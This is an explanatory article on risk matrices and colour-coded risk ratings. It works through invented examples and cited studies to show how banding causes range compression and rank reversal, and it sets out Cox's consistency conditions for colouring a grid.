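# Risk matrices and color-coded ratings as summaries of technical risk

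## How a risk matrix turns a finding into a color

A risk matrix is a grid for sorting risks. One axis gives the likelihood of a harmful event, the other its severity, and each cell has a score or a color, usually green, yellow (or amber) or red. Many users call it a heat map. Engineers, companies and governments use these grids to decide which risks to deal with first. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists applications that include terrorism analysis, highway construction and climate change. Project managers use the same colors without the grid to report whether work is on track.

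Each color in a risk matrix summarizes, or should summarize, a technical finding for people who may never read the analysis. Someone has examined a system and concluded that a particular thing may go wrong with it, with some probability and some consequences.

### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood is the probability that a harmful event happens within a stated period. The period matters because a 10% chance each year comes to about 41% over five years if the years are independent. Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens. Analysts may measure it in money, deaths, injuries, environmental damage, or a mixture of these.

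Multiplying probability by loss gives the expected loss. A 10% chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $200,000, which is the average loss per risk for someone who holds many such risks. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an oil-industry journal's synopsis of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, defines "risk" in a risk matrix as this product. The measure is convenient but ignores the spread of outcomes. A 0.01% chance of losing $2 billion also has an expected loss of $200,000, but a firm that could easily absorb a $2 million loss might not survive a $2 billion one.

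Some writers think likelihood and consequence are not enough to describe a risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk as a list of triplets: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, adds how the decision maker feels about the outcomes, and argues that colors mean nothing unless the decision maker has chosen them. This seems right for a color that means "unacceptable", which has to express the decision maker's view of the outcome. Expected loss is still a fair check on a matrix, because anyone can compute it from the same two inputs.

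### What the band numbers mean

Probability and money are both measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero. This means that 40% is twice 20%, $6 million is three times $2 million, and multiplying a probability by a loss gives a meaningful amount. A risk matrix replaces these quantities with bands, such as "1% to 5%" or "medium", and usually numbers the bands from 1 upward. These numbers form an ordinal scale, so they show that band 4 is above band 2 but not how far above.

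Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, takes this distinction from the psychologist S. S. Stevens and points out that addition and multiplication are not defined on an ordinal scale, where numbers are placeholders for class names. Few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but replacing the words with 4 and 3 makes the multiplication look reasonable.

When a matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, the way the ranks are numbered can change which of two risks comes out worse. Krisper lists several ways in which practitioners number five ranks, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both keep the ranks in order. Under the first numbering, a risk in the lowest likelihood band and the highest severity band scores 1 × 5 = 5, while one in the second likelihood band and the third severity band scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the second risk comes out worse.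 Under the doubling numbering, the same risks score 1 × 16 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the first comes out worse.

The one exception is a matrix in which each band covers a factor of ten. The band numbers are then in effect rounded logarithms, so adding them approximates the logarithm of the expected loss. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* shows a grid of this kind from the International Maritime Organization, in which the cell value is the frequency index plus the severity index. Most matrices lack this logarithmic basis. Wall finds that their users most often multiply the two numbers and have no guidance on which formula to choose.

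### Building the matrix and placing a risk in it

A team first divides each axis into bands, typically three to eight according to the Ministry of Defence. JPT reports that five by five is the most common size in the oil industry, and that companies generally make the grid square although there is no technical reason to. The team may define its bands in words alone ("remote", "frequent"), in rough terms ("about once a year on one site") or by numerical limits. It also has to decide whether each cell will hold a word, a score, a class letter or a color, and what people must do in response to each color. In the usual oil-industry scheme, green means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means somebody must act.

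Organizations choose different limits. One set of sample bands from JPT labels a probability between 10% and 20% "seldom". The *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) from Staffordshire Prepared, a local emergency-planning partnership in England, labels anything between 5% and 25% "high". A 15% chance is therefore "seldom" on the first grid and "high" on the second, although both give it a score of 4.

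Next the team describes the event. The description can determine the rating, because a single hazard usually has many possible outcomes, each with its own likelihood. A fire, for example, may harm nobody or kill several people. The British government deals with this by assessing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. The Ministry of Defence warns about a related problem it calls accident splitting, in which an analyst lists one safety issue as two or more separate accidents and so makes the risk of each look lower.

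The next step is estimation, which may rely on expert judgment, records of similar systems, or detailed models such as fault trees, which trace how component failures combine into an accident. The experts often know the grid by this point, and the Ministry of Defence notes that they may, consciously or not, favor estimates that fall in a cell with less management scrutiny. When a color triggers extra work, the prospect of that work can therefore influence the estimates that determine the color.

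The assessor then finds the row and column for the risk. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, puts different kinds of harm on one severity scale. Its worst category, Catastrophic, covers any mishap that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical starts at $1 million, Marginal at $100,000, and Negligible covers the rest, each with its own list of injuries and environmental effects. Probability runs from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable), with F for hazards that designers have eliminated. The severity number and probability letter form a code that determines the rating. A catastrophic mishap of frequent probability is 1A, rated High, and one of remote probability is 1D, rated Serious. The number 1 marks the worst severity in this grid but the mildest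 in the British grids.

Finally, the team ranks the risks by score or color and decides which to treat. How a score was calculated can be unclear. Wall reproduces a US Army grid that gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence a weight of 0.6, and describes the cell value as a product, but the printed values are weighted sums (a likelihood of 5 and a consequence of 4 give 4.4). The label also affects who must agree to accept a risk. Under the 2012 standard, a representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a risk rated Serious or High. This agreement is not required for a risk rated Medium.

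### Where matrices come from and who uses them

The American military did much to establish the method. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), which replaced a 1969 standard, already had four severity categories and six probability levels, and it suggested ranking hazards by assigning numbers to both and combining them. Its section on risk assessment has no grid, and it advised that severity alone would generally be enough early in a design, when engineers can still remove the hazard. The 2012 edition combines severity and probability in a grid.

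A committee set some of the probability cut-offs without a fully scientific basis, according to 2005 conference slides in the archive of the NDIA, the US defense industry's association. The committee had too few levels to lower the limit by a factor of ten each time, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed too low to approach.

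The risk matrix also has roots in nuclear safety. Francis Claude (2019), reviewing an article by F. R. Farmer 50 years after it appeared, connects probability-impact matrices with that heritage and objects that other industries took it over without adapting it to their own problems. General management standards then spread the matrix further. Cox credits MIL-STD-882C and the Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360:1999 with encouraging many organizations and consultants to adopt it. The current international handbook of techniques, IEC 31010:2019, also includes it. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), an identical national edition of that handbook, has a separate heading for techniques that provide a measure of risk, but places the matrix among techniques for recording and reporting, although many organizations use it to set priorities.

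Oil and gas companies use risk matrices heavily. JPT reports that more than 100 papers document applications of them, and that the American Petroleum Institute, the Norwegian standards body NORSOK and ISO recommend them. The American Petroleum Institute uses them to decide which equipment to inspect first.

The best-known public example is probably the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal security assessment, published in July 2026. It covers 95 risks, which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) plots on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25% and over 25%. They apply over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A future pandemic is rated 4 for likelihood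 and 5 for impact. The grid does not show climate change, antimicrobial resistance or the evolving effects of artificial intelligence as risks of their own; the government treats them as chronic risks and assesses them by a separate method.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, explains this design. Each likelihood band covers probabilities about five times as high as the one before, so that very different risks fit on one page. The top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the register is fairly unlikely. A common scale lets a planner compare a flood with a cyberattack.

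This ease of comparison accounts for much of the appeal of matrices. Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach to risk matrices?*, attribute their popularity to the natural fit between a two-dimensional idea and a grid, and to a design that appears simple and transparent. The Ministry of Defence values them for rough early screening and for showing senior managers the main risks without too much detail. Defenders also argue that a matrix is the only option when data are scarce, though Wall replies that the experts who fill in the grid could help build a quantitative model instead. The appeal of matrices is better documented than their effect on decisions. Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve risk management, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do.

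### A lossy summary, and four risks to test it on

A simple invented matrix makes the mechanics easier to follow. Its likelihood bands refer to one year, its score is the product of the two band numbers, and the colors are green for scores of 4 or less, amber for 5 to 12 and red for 15 or more. (No product of two numbers from 1 to 5 equals 13 or 14.)

| Yearly likelihood | Loss under $0.1M (1) | $0.1M to $1M (2) | $1M to $10M (3) | $10M to $100M (4) | Over $100M (5) |
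|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% (5) | 5 amber | 10 amber | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 20% to 50% (4) | 4 green | 8 amber | 12 amber | 16 red | 20 red |
| 5% to 20% (3) | 3 green | 6 amber | 9 amber | 12 amber | 15 red |
| 1% to 5% (2) | 2 green | 4 green | 6 amber | 8 amber | 10 amber |
| Under 1% (1) | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 amber |

The matrix is a many-to-one mapping, meaning that different findings can receive the same label. It starts from a probability and a loss, which can take indefinitely many values. Banding reduces these to 25 cells, multiplication reduces the cells to 14 distinct scores, and coloring reduces the scores to three colors. None of these steps is reversible, so the label is a lossy summary of the finding. A manager who knows only that a risk scored 12 cannot tell whether it has a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3 or the other way round,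 and a manager who knows only that it is amber cannot tell which of eleven cells it came from.

Losing information is not a fault in itself. Expected loss also gives different risks the same value, as in the example of the two risks worth $200,000, but its users know which quantity they have kept and can calculate with it. Critics of matrices object to the particular information that matrices lose or distort, and they discuss these problems as range compression, rank reversal and false precision.

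Four invented risks, A to D, are the test cases. For simplicity, each has one exact probability and one exact loss, which real findings seldom have.

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Bands (likelihood × loss) | Score | Color | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $9M | 4 × 3 | 12 | Amber | $4.05M |
| B | 21% | $1.1M | 4 × 3 | 12 | Amber | $0.231M |
| C | 0.9% | $5bn | 1 × 5 | 5 | Amber | $45M |
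| D | 55% | $1.2M | 5 × 3 | 15 | Red | $0.66M |

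## Range compression: different risks in the same band

Risks A and B fall in the same cell of the invented matrix, although A's expected loss is about 17.5 times B's. Cox uses the term range compression for giving identical ratings to risks of very different size.

### How much one cell can hide

The limits of the two bands determine how far apart two risks in the same cell can be. The smallest expected loss in a cell combines its lowest probability with its lowest loss, and the largest combines the two highest values. Dividing one by the other gives

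largest ÷ smallest = (highest probability ÷ lowest probability) × (highest loss ÷ lowest loss).

A and B are near opposite corners of the same cell, where probability ranges from 20% to 50% and loss from $1 million to $10 million. The largest expected loss in the cell ($5 million a year) is therefore 25 times the smallest ($200,000 a year).

Scores and colors cover wider ranges than single cells. A score of 12 can also mean likelihood 3 and severity 4, where the expected loss can reach $20 million, so two risks that score 12 can differ by a factor of 100. Amber covers a still wider range, from $5,000 to $20 million a year, a factor of 4,000, even excluding cells with an open-ended top band or a band that reaches down to zero. Wall points to the same problem in the US Army grid, which has 20 cells in four colors, with scores from 3.8 to 4.4 in the red cells. He takes the printed scores as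 evidence that users need more detail than the colors provide.

Banding also exaggerates small differences at the borders between bands. Krisper notes that a slight change in an estimate can move a risk into the next band, and that when a matrix multiplies its band numbers, moving from band 2 to band 1 halves the score. On the invented matrix, a 19% chance of losing $5 million scores 9 and a 21% chance scores 12. Their expected losses differ by about a tenth, far less than those of A and B.

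### The open-ended top band

The formula gives no maximum for a band without an upper limit. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, illustrates this with a drilling matrix that an article in the trade magazine *World Oil* had presented as typical of the industry. Its worst loss category covers everything above $20 million. A loss just over that limit gets the same severity score as one 2,500 times as large, about $50 billion, which is the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout of 2010. In all the matrices the paper reviewed, the top consequence band had no upper limit.

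Scales in other fields also put very different risks in the same category. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) describes a scale for human morbidity whose top category is "more than 20%" and warns that such a catch-all hides outliers. In aviation, according to a guest post published by Wolters Kluwer, an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization has only the mass-casualty category for an accident with one or two deaths.

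The UK Ministry of Defence sensibly requires each axis to span the full range of outcomes considered possible. An open-ended band is an easy way to meet this requirement because it has room for any loss above its lower limit, but a reader learns only that the loss exceeds that limit.

This matters because a matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity can give a catastrophic risk a middling rating, and the risk may then not receive full attention. Risk C, a $5 billion loss, is only amber. A 0.001% chance of losing $110 million falls in the same cell, but C's expected loss is $45 million a year against $1,100, or about 41,000 times as large. The gap can be this wide because the loss band has no upper limit and the likelihood band reaches down to zero. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, makes the general point that the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood covers the largest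 part of the "risk space". The rating therefore leaves the most uncertainty about the size of the events that matter most in process safety.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also measure the compression along a single axis. They adapt the "lie factor", which Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, used for charts whose proportions misrepresent the data. They divide the relative change in the underlying value by the relative change in the score. In the drilling matrix, the midpoint of the loss band is $625,000 for a score of 3 and $3 million for a score of 4. The loss rises by 380% while the score rises by 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. In nine oil-industry papers, the average factor exceeded 1 on at least one axis. One paper reached 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probability, even though Thomas and colleagues excluded the open-ended top band, which would have made the consequence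 factor infinite.

The lie factor assumes that people read a score of 4 as a third more than a score of 3. Any scale whose bands rise by multiples, even a sensible logarithmic one, will therefore have a high lie factor. A high lie factor is a good argument against treating scores as amounts, but a weaker one against the bands themselves.

### How many pairs of risks a matrix can put in order

People use matrices to rank risks, so it matters how often two ratings are enough to tell which risk is larger. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains Cox's answer for the simplest case, a two-by-two matrix. The answer assumes that likelihood and severity are independent, that each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that the size of a risk is their product.

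Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 1, with the border between low and high at 1/2. A risk that is low on both axes has a product between 0 and 1/4, and one that is high on both has a product between 1/4 and 1. These ranges meet only at 1/4, so a high-rated risk is always larger than a low-rated one. A risk that is high on one axis and low on the other is rated medium, and its product can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. This range overlaps both of the others, so the ratings alone can't show whether a medium risk is larger or smaller than any other risk.

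A randomly chosen risk has a 1/4 probability of falling in each of the four cells. Either risk in a pair can be the high one and the other the low one, so the probability of drawing a pair that can be ordered with certainty from the ratings is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8, or 12.5%.

The other 87.5% of pairs are not all guesses. The same assumptions also give the probability that the ratings put a pair in the right order:

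| Ratings of the two risks | Share of all pairs | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| One high, one low | 12.5% | 100% |
| One high, one medium | 25% | 98% |
| One medium, one low | 25% | 83% |
| Both the same | 37.5% | 50%, by guessing |

Someone who ranks risks by rating and tosses a coin for ties orders about 76% of pairs correctly. This is well above chance, even though the grid is crude, and most of the errors come from ties.

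Cox claims that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs, "e.g., less than 10%". "Correctly and unambiguously" is a strict test, which the 98% row of the table would fail. The percentage also depends on where the risks lie. If every red risk is larger than every green one, and the amber risks overlap with both, then the colors determine the order of a random pair with probability 2 × (share of red) × (share of green). With 10% of risks red and 40% green, this is 8%. But on a four-by-four grid with evenly spread risks and the one coloring that satisfies Cox's consistency rules, seven cells are green and four are red, which gives about 22%. His 10% is best read as an illustration of how low the figure can be, since it is higher for some grids.

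Range compression can be much worse when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. In many settings, frequent mishaps are mild and severe ones are rare. If severity in the two-by-two case always equaled one minus likelihood, every risk would be high on one axis and low on the other. All of them would be rated medium, so the ratings would not rank any risk above another.

### Information and the habit of choosing the middle

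In information theory, a label with *n* possible values carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally probable answers. Three colors therefore carry at most about 1.58 bits, the 14 scores of the invented matrix about 3.81, and its 25 cells about 4.64. Someone who receives only the color gets at most about a third of the information the cell could convey. One bit would be enough to decide between two options if it indicated the right one, but 1.58 bits per risk is very little for ranking forty risks.

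A label carries as much information as it can only when all its values are equally common, and raters seem to prefer some values to others. Critics cite a figure from Douglas Hubbard's 2009 book *The Failure of Risk Management*. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* reports that Hubbard's own analysis found that 75% of all responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Thomas and colleagues add that the data came from information-technology projects. Neither account gives the number of ratings.

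If raters did this on both axes independently, about 56% of all risks would land in four of the 25 cells. With the other ratings spread evenly, the cell would carry about 3.9 bits of information, down from 4.64 when all cells are equally common, and the color would carry about 1.38 bits, down from 1.54. This habit loses much less information than the step from cells to colors. It also makes the border between 3 and 4 unusually important. On the invented matrix, for example, moving the likelihood from 3 to 4 turns a risk of severity 4 from amber to red.

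Thomas and colleagues looked for the same habit in six oil-industry papers, each with more than 15 rated outcomes. They found that 83% of probability scores and 52% of consequence scores were "centered", meaning 2, 3 or 4 on a five-point scale. Evenly spread ratings would put 60% in that range, so the probability scores show some clustering and the consequence scores show none. Thomas and colleagues say the 83% figure confirms Hubbard's result, but Hubbard's figure covers only scores of 3 and 4.

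*Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009) also reports that likelihood ratings in matrix data from industry clustered at the center, while consequence ratings were systematically too high. The evidence that raters prefer the middle is therefore better for likelihood than for severity. Even for likelihood, the clustering does not prove bias, because the risks that a company lists may really be of middling likelihood.

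### More bands

The obvious fix is to use narrower bands. Suppose the designers split the likelihood and loss bands of the cell containing A and B, each into two parts with the same ratio of upper to lower limit. The new borders are at about 32% and $3.2 million. The largest ratio between risks within each new cell is then 5 instead of 25, and A and B no longer share a cell.

More bands also let readers who can see each risk's cell rank more pairs of risks with certainty. If risks are evenly spread and bands are equally wide, they can rank 12.5% of pairs with a two-by-two grid, as before, 32% with a three-by-three grid, and 54% with a five-by-five grid. Readers who see only three colors gain much less, because three colors can convey at most 1.58 bits however many cells the grid has.

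Splitting every band of a five-by-five grid in two produces 100 cells and makes rating harder, because assessors must now decide whether a probability is above or below 32%. Krisper notes that coarse scales are easier to judge, and that an even number of levels makes raters lean one way or the other because it has no neutral middle. He also suggests adding a level more extreme than any that raters should need, because people avoid the ends of a scale. The value of the extra bands depends on how good the estimates are. Rozell accepts a shared label where nobody knows enough to rank the risks within it, but advises against it where people believe that one risk is larger than another.

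JPT reports that there is no scientific method for setting the width of the bands, and that many practitioners copy the ranges in their company's guidance. Thomas and colleagues tested how much the choice matters, using three possible outcomes of a drilling problem: severe loss of drilling fluid (probability 40%), a well-control problem (10%) and a blowout (5%). They kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and made the upper limit of each later band a fixed multiple of the previous band's limit.

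With a multiple of 2.15, the well-control problem ranked first with a score of 25, and severe fluid loss and the blowout tied at 24. With a multiple of 2.25 and no change to the well, severe fluid loss ranked first with 24, well control scored 20 and the blowout came last with 18. The ranking depended on the multiple in three of the four arrangements tested, which differed in their loss bands and in the direction the bands were numbered.

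### Logarithmic bands

On a logarithmic scale, every band covers the same ratio. Krisper compares linear and logarithmic bands for values from 0 to 100. Five linear bands are each 20 wide, so the lowest includes both 0.01 and 20, which differ by a factor of 2,000, while values in the highest differ by at most a quarter. Five logarithmic bands have upper limits of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, so values in the same band differ by at most a factor of ten, except in the lowest band, which starts at zero. Distinguishing the small values on a linear scale would take 1,000 bands, each 0.1 wide.

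This design handles the open-ended top band well. The invented matrix already uses tenfold bands for most losses, and replacing "over $100 million" with three more would extend the scale to $100 billion. C's loss of $5 billion would then share a band only with losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. Similarly, a band from 0.1% to 1% would limit the probabilities grouped with C's. The largest ratio between expected losses in C's cell, which is currently unlimited, would fall to 100.

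Tenfold bands on both axes also make it meaningful to add the band numbers, as in the International Maritime Organization's grid. Each cell covers a factor of 100 in expected loss, and each extra point in the sum raises both ends of that range tenfold. A risk whose sum is at least two points higher than another's is therefore always the larger one, or equal if both lie exactly on a border. If the sums differ by only one point, either risk could be larger.

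A factor of 100 is still a large difference between risks in the same cell. Bands of this kind also put most of the scale's absolute range at the top. In one of the oil-industry papers, the highest bounded consequence band covered 90% of the range. Users of such a grid need to know that a step from 4 to 5 means ten times the loss, but Primatech observes that practitioners tend to think of the levels as linear because they are labeled with ordinary numbers.

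## Rank reversal: when the smaller risk gets the worse color

On the invented matrix, D is red and C is amber, although C's expected loss of $45 million a year is about 68 times D's $0.66 million. A manager who deals with red risks first will spend money on D before C. This is a rank reversal, in which a matrix gives the worse rating to the smaller of two risks. Unlike range compression, which leaves the manager unable to tell which risk is larger, a rank reversal leads the manager to pick the wrong one.

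The reversal happens because the scores shrink the difference in loss much more than the difference in likelihood. C's loss is about 4,200 times D's, but C scores 5 for severity and D scores 3. D is about 61 times as likely as C, and it scores 5 for likelihood while C scores 1. Multiplying the scores gives D 15 points and C 5.

A and D are also in the wrong order. A is almost as likely as D and would cost 7.5 times as much, but its likelihood of 45% is just below the 50% border, so it is amber.

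Rejecting expected loss as the measure of risk doesn't rescue this ranking, because a firm that fears ruin would worry even more about C.

### Leaks, planes and pathogens

Krisper retells a case from Cox that uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce spill is rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the 10-pound spill is rated a high risk because its severity is marginal or even critical. But the leak with the lower rating loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other.

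This reversal happens because the frequency scale gives the same rating to 840 spills a week and one spill a week. An assessor who described the small leak as a continuous loss of 52.5 pounds a week would probably have rated it at least as severe as the weekly spill.

Krisper compares a car that leaks half a liter of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 liters every six months. On a four-by-four grid, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1, so the car's risk score is 6 and the plane's is 4. But the plane loses 200 liters a year, and the car loses only 26. Krisper puts the car's yearly loss at about 100 liters, so the reversal is worse than he claims. It also depends on how the assessor rates the plane's two leaks a year, which fall between the "yearly" and "monthly" bands. Choosing "monthly" would raise the plane's score to 8.

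Reversals can occur without a grid. Rozell describes two imaginary bioterrorism agents, each with three attributes scored from 1 to 6, where 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high. The first agent scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4, 4 and 4. The first is therefore rated medium, medium and high, so it looks worse than the second, which is rated medium on all three. If the true risk is the product of the three scores, the second agent is worse, by 64 to 54. (Rozell gives the first product as 36, but this error does not change the order.) If the true risk is the sum, the two are equal.

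Some organizations use matrices to issue public warnings as well as to rank risks. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) mentions "potentially perverse warning outcomes" as one difficulty and proposes a way to derive warning levels from probabilistic forecasts of hazard severity.

### Curved lines and straight edges

Better colors would remove some reversals, but no coloring can remove them all. The reason is geometric. Put severity on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical axis, and take all the risks with the same expected loss *k*. They satisfy

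likelihood = *k* ÷ severity,

which is a curve that falls from the upper left to the lower right. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve can't run along an edge. It has to cross from cell to cell, and risks of exactly the same size end up in different cells. Each of the following risks has an expected loss of $0.72 million a year on the invented matrix:

| Yearly likelihood | Loss | Score | Color |
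|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.2M | 15 | Red |
| 24% | $3M | 12 | Amber |
| 4% | $18M | 8 | Amber |
| 0.9% | $80M | 4 | Green |

The ranges of risk covered by neighboring cells always overlap, so some risks just below the edge they share are larger than some just above it. *Risk Matrices in Process Safety*, a set of conference slides from PrimaTech, identifies the mistaken assumption behind the usual design, which is that each cell covers a separate range.

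### Three conditions for a sensible coloring

A grid can't reproduce the order of risks exactly, so Cox asks what it can still guarantee. Eight to Late explains his three conditions, which assume that both axes start at zero, severity has a maximum, and risk equals likelihood times severity.

The first condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell, but it does not constrain the colors in between.

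The second condition, betweenness, requires any line that rises from a green cell to a red one, with likelihood and severity both increasing, to pass through at least one cell that is neither color. Otherwise, a slight increase in both estimates could turn a green risk red.

The third is consistent coloring. Ideally, equal risks would have the same color. The curves make that impossible, so Cox requires it only for red and green. A cell is red if its risks are at least as large as those in other red cells and larger than any in a green cell. The rule for green is the reverse. A cell gets an intermediate color only if it lies between red and green cells, or if it contains some risks larger than some in red cells and others smaller than some in green cells.

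The invented matrix fails the first condition. D is red with an expected loss of $0.66 million, while the last risk in the table above is green with a larger expected loss of $0.72 million.

### Two lemmas and a theorem

Weak consistency has two easily proved consequences. The first is that no red cell can share an edge with a green cell. Suppose one did. The curve of equal risk through the middle of the shared edge slopes downward, so it enters both cells. The green cell contains points just above the curve, where the risk is larger than on it, and the red cell contains points just below, where the risk is smaller. Some green risks are therefore larger than some red ones, which contradicts weak consistency.

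According to the second lemma, if the lower-left cell is green, no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. Every cell in the bottom row contains likelihoods, and therefore risks, arbitrarily close to zero. The green corner cell contains some risks that are clearly above zero, so a red cell in the bottom row would contain risks smaller than some green ones. The same argument works for the left column, where severity approaches zero.

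A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colors. With only red and green, any path of neighboring cells from the green corner to a red cell would cross an edge between the two colors, which is impossible by the first lemma.

The lemmas are necessary but not sufficient conditions. The invented matrix satisfies them, since no red cell touches a green one and the bottom row and left column contain no red, yet it has a green risk larger than D. Changing one green cell to amber, the one for losses of $10 million to $100 million with a likelihood under 1%, would correct this. The largest green risk would then be $100,000 a year, and the smallest red one $500,000.

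Cox's theorem adds the other two conditions. If a matrix satisfies all three, every cell in the left column and the bottom row is green, and no cell in the second column or second row is red. Eight to Late only outlines the proof. The second lemma rules out red in the left column and bottom row. Low-risk curves that pass through the green corner cell also pass through each of the other cells there, so consistent coloring and betweenness together rule out an intermediate color. Cells in the second column and second row can't be red because they touch green ones.

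This leaves exactly one three-color scheme for a three-by-three grid and one for a four-by-four grid. The three-by-three grid has a single red cell in the upper right corner, three yellow cells around it, and green everywhere else. The four-by-four grid looks like this:

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Likelihood 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
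| Likelihood 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Likelihood 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

For a five-by-five grid there are two possible schemes, according to Krisper.

In both of the smaller grids, the color depends only on the smaller of the two band numbers. A cell is green if that number is 1, yellow if it is 2, and red if it is 3 or higher.

### The price of consistency

A matrix that follows these rules must color every risk in the lowest likelihood band green, however severe it is. On a four-by-four grid with equal bands, that band goes up to 25%, so a 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, a rating few safety managers would accept.

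The green rating is nevertheless correct by the standard of weak consistency. If severity also runs from 0 to 1, the size of this risk is 0.24, and every red risk is at least 0.25. But some yellow risks are much smaller than this green one. A yellow risk with a likelihood of 0.26 and a severity of 0.26 has a size of only 0.068, so the green risk is about 3.5 times as large. Yellow risks can also be larger than red ones. A yellow risk with a likelihood of 0.99 and a severity of 0.49 has a size of 0.485, nearly twice that of a red risk with 0.51 on both axes. Even a matrix that meets the standard therefore reverses the order of some risks, although never of a red and a green one.

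Thomas and colleagues explain that Cox uses yellow cells mainly to keep red and green apart, whereas the oil industry uses yellow to mean a medium risk. All 30 petroleum papers they reviewed used yellow this way, and all 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, the coloring allowed a yellow risk to have a larger expected loss than red ones. In Thomas and colleagues' example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million. The largest red risk in the example, a 45% chance of losing $25 million, has an expected loss of $11.25 million.

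Other designers have also rated very unlikely catastrophes above the lowest class. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces an example grid from an older British defence standard, with four classes from A (worst) to D. The grid puts a catastrophic accident of "incredible" likelihood in class C, although a strict reading of Cox's theorem would put the whole bottom row in class D.

The theorem also requires a worst possible severity, which an open-ended top band does not have. C is hard to color because its cell therefore holds both negligible and enormous risks. If the cell were red, some of its risks would be smaller than some green ones, and if it were green, some would be larger than some red ones. That leaves amber, which is still wrong for C, so only different bands can fix the problem.

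### When a coin toss does better

Cox makes the stronger claim in his paper's abstract that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. On a two-by-two matrix with independent likelihoods and severities, the ratings put about 76% of pairs of risks in the right order if ties are broken by a coin toss, but they can do much worse when the correlation is negative.

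In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) write Cox's theoretical case as frequency = *z* − severity, where *z* is a constant. Suppose *z* is 0.75, the borders are at 0.5, and the ratings are the same as before.

| Severity | Likelihood | Size of the risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
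| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every medium risk in the table is smaller than every low one, and the same is true along the whole line. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal and falls as they move apart. The low risks are in the middle of the line, with severities between 0.25 and 0.5, and their sizes run from 0.125 to about 0.141. The medium risks are toward the two ends, where the product is below 0.125. No risk on the line is rated high, because a high rating requires a sum of more than 1.

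If the severities are evenly spread, two-thirds of the risks are medium and one-third are low. A random pair has one of each with probability 4/9, and the matrix ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order. The other 5/9 of pairs are ties, and tossing a coin orders half of them correctly. Using the matrix and tossing a coin for ties therefore orders about 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

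This result depends on where the risks lie relative to the cell borders as well as on the correlation. If *z* is 1.25 instead of 0.75, likelihood and severity are just as strongly correlated, but the middle of the line is in the high cell and both ends are medium. Every high risk is then larger than every medium one, and about 72% of pairs come out in the right order. Eight to Late therefore overgeneralizes in writing that a random ranking beats the matrix if the correlation is negative. For this kind of line, the total inversion happens only when *z* is between 0.5 and 1.

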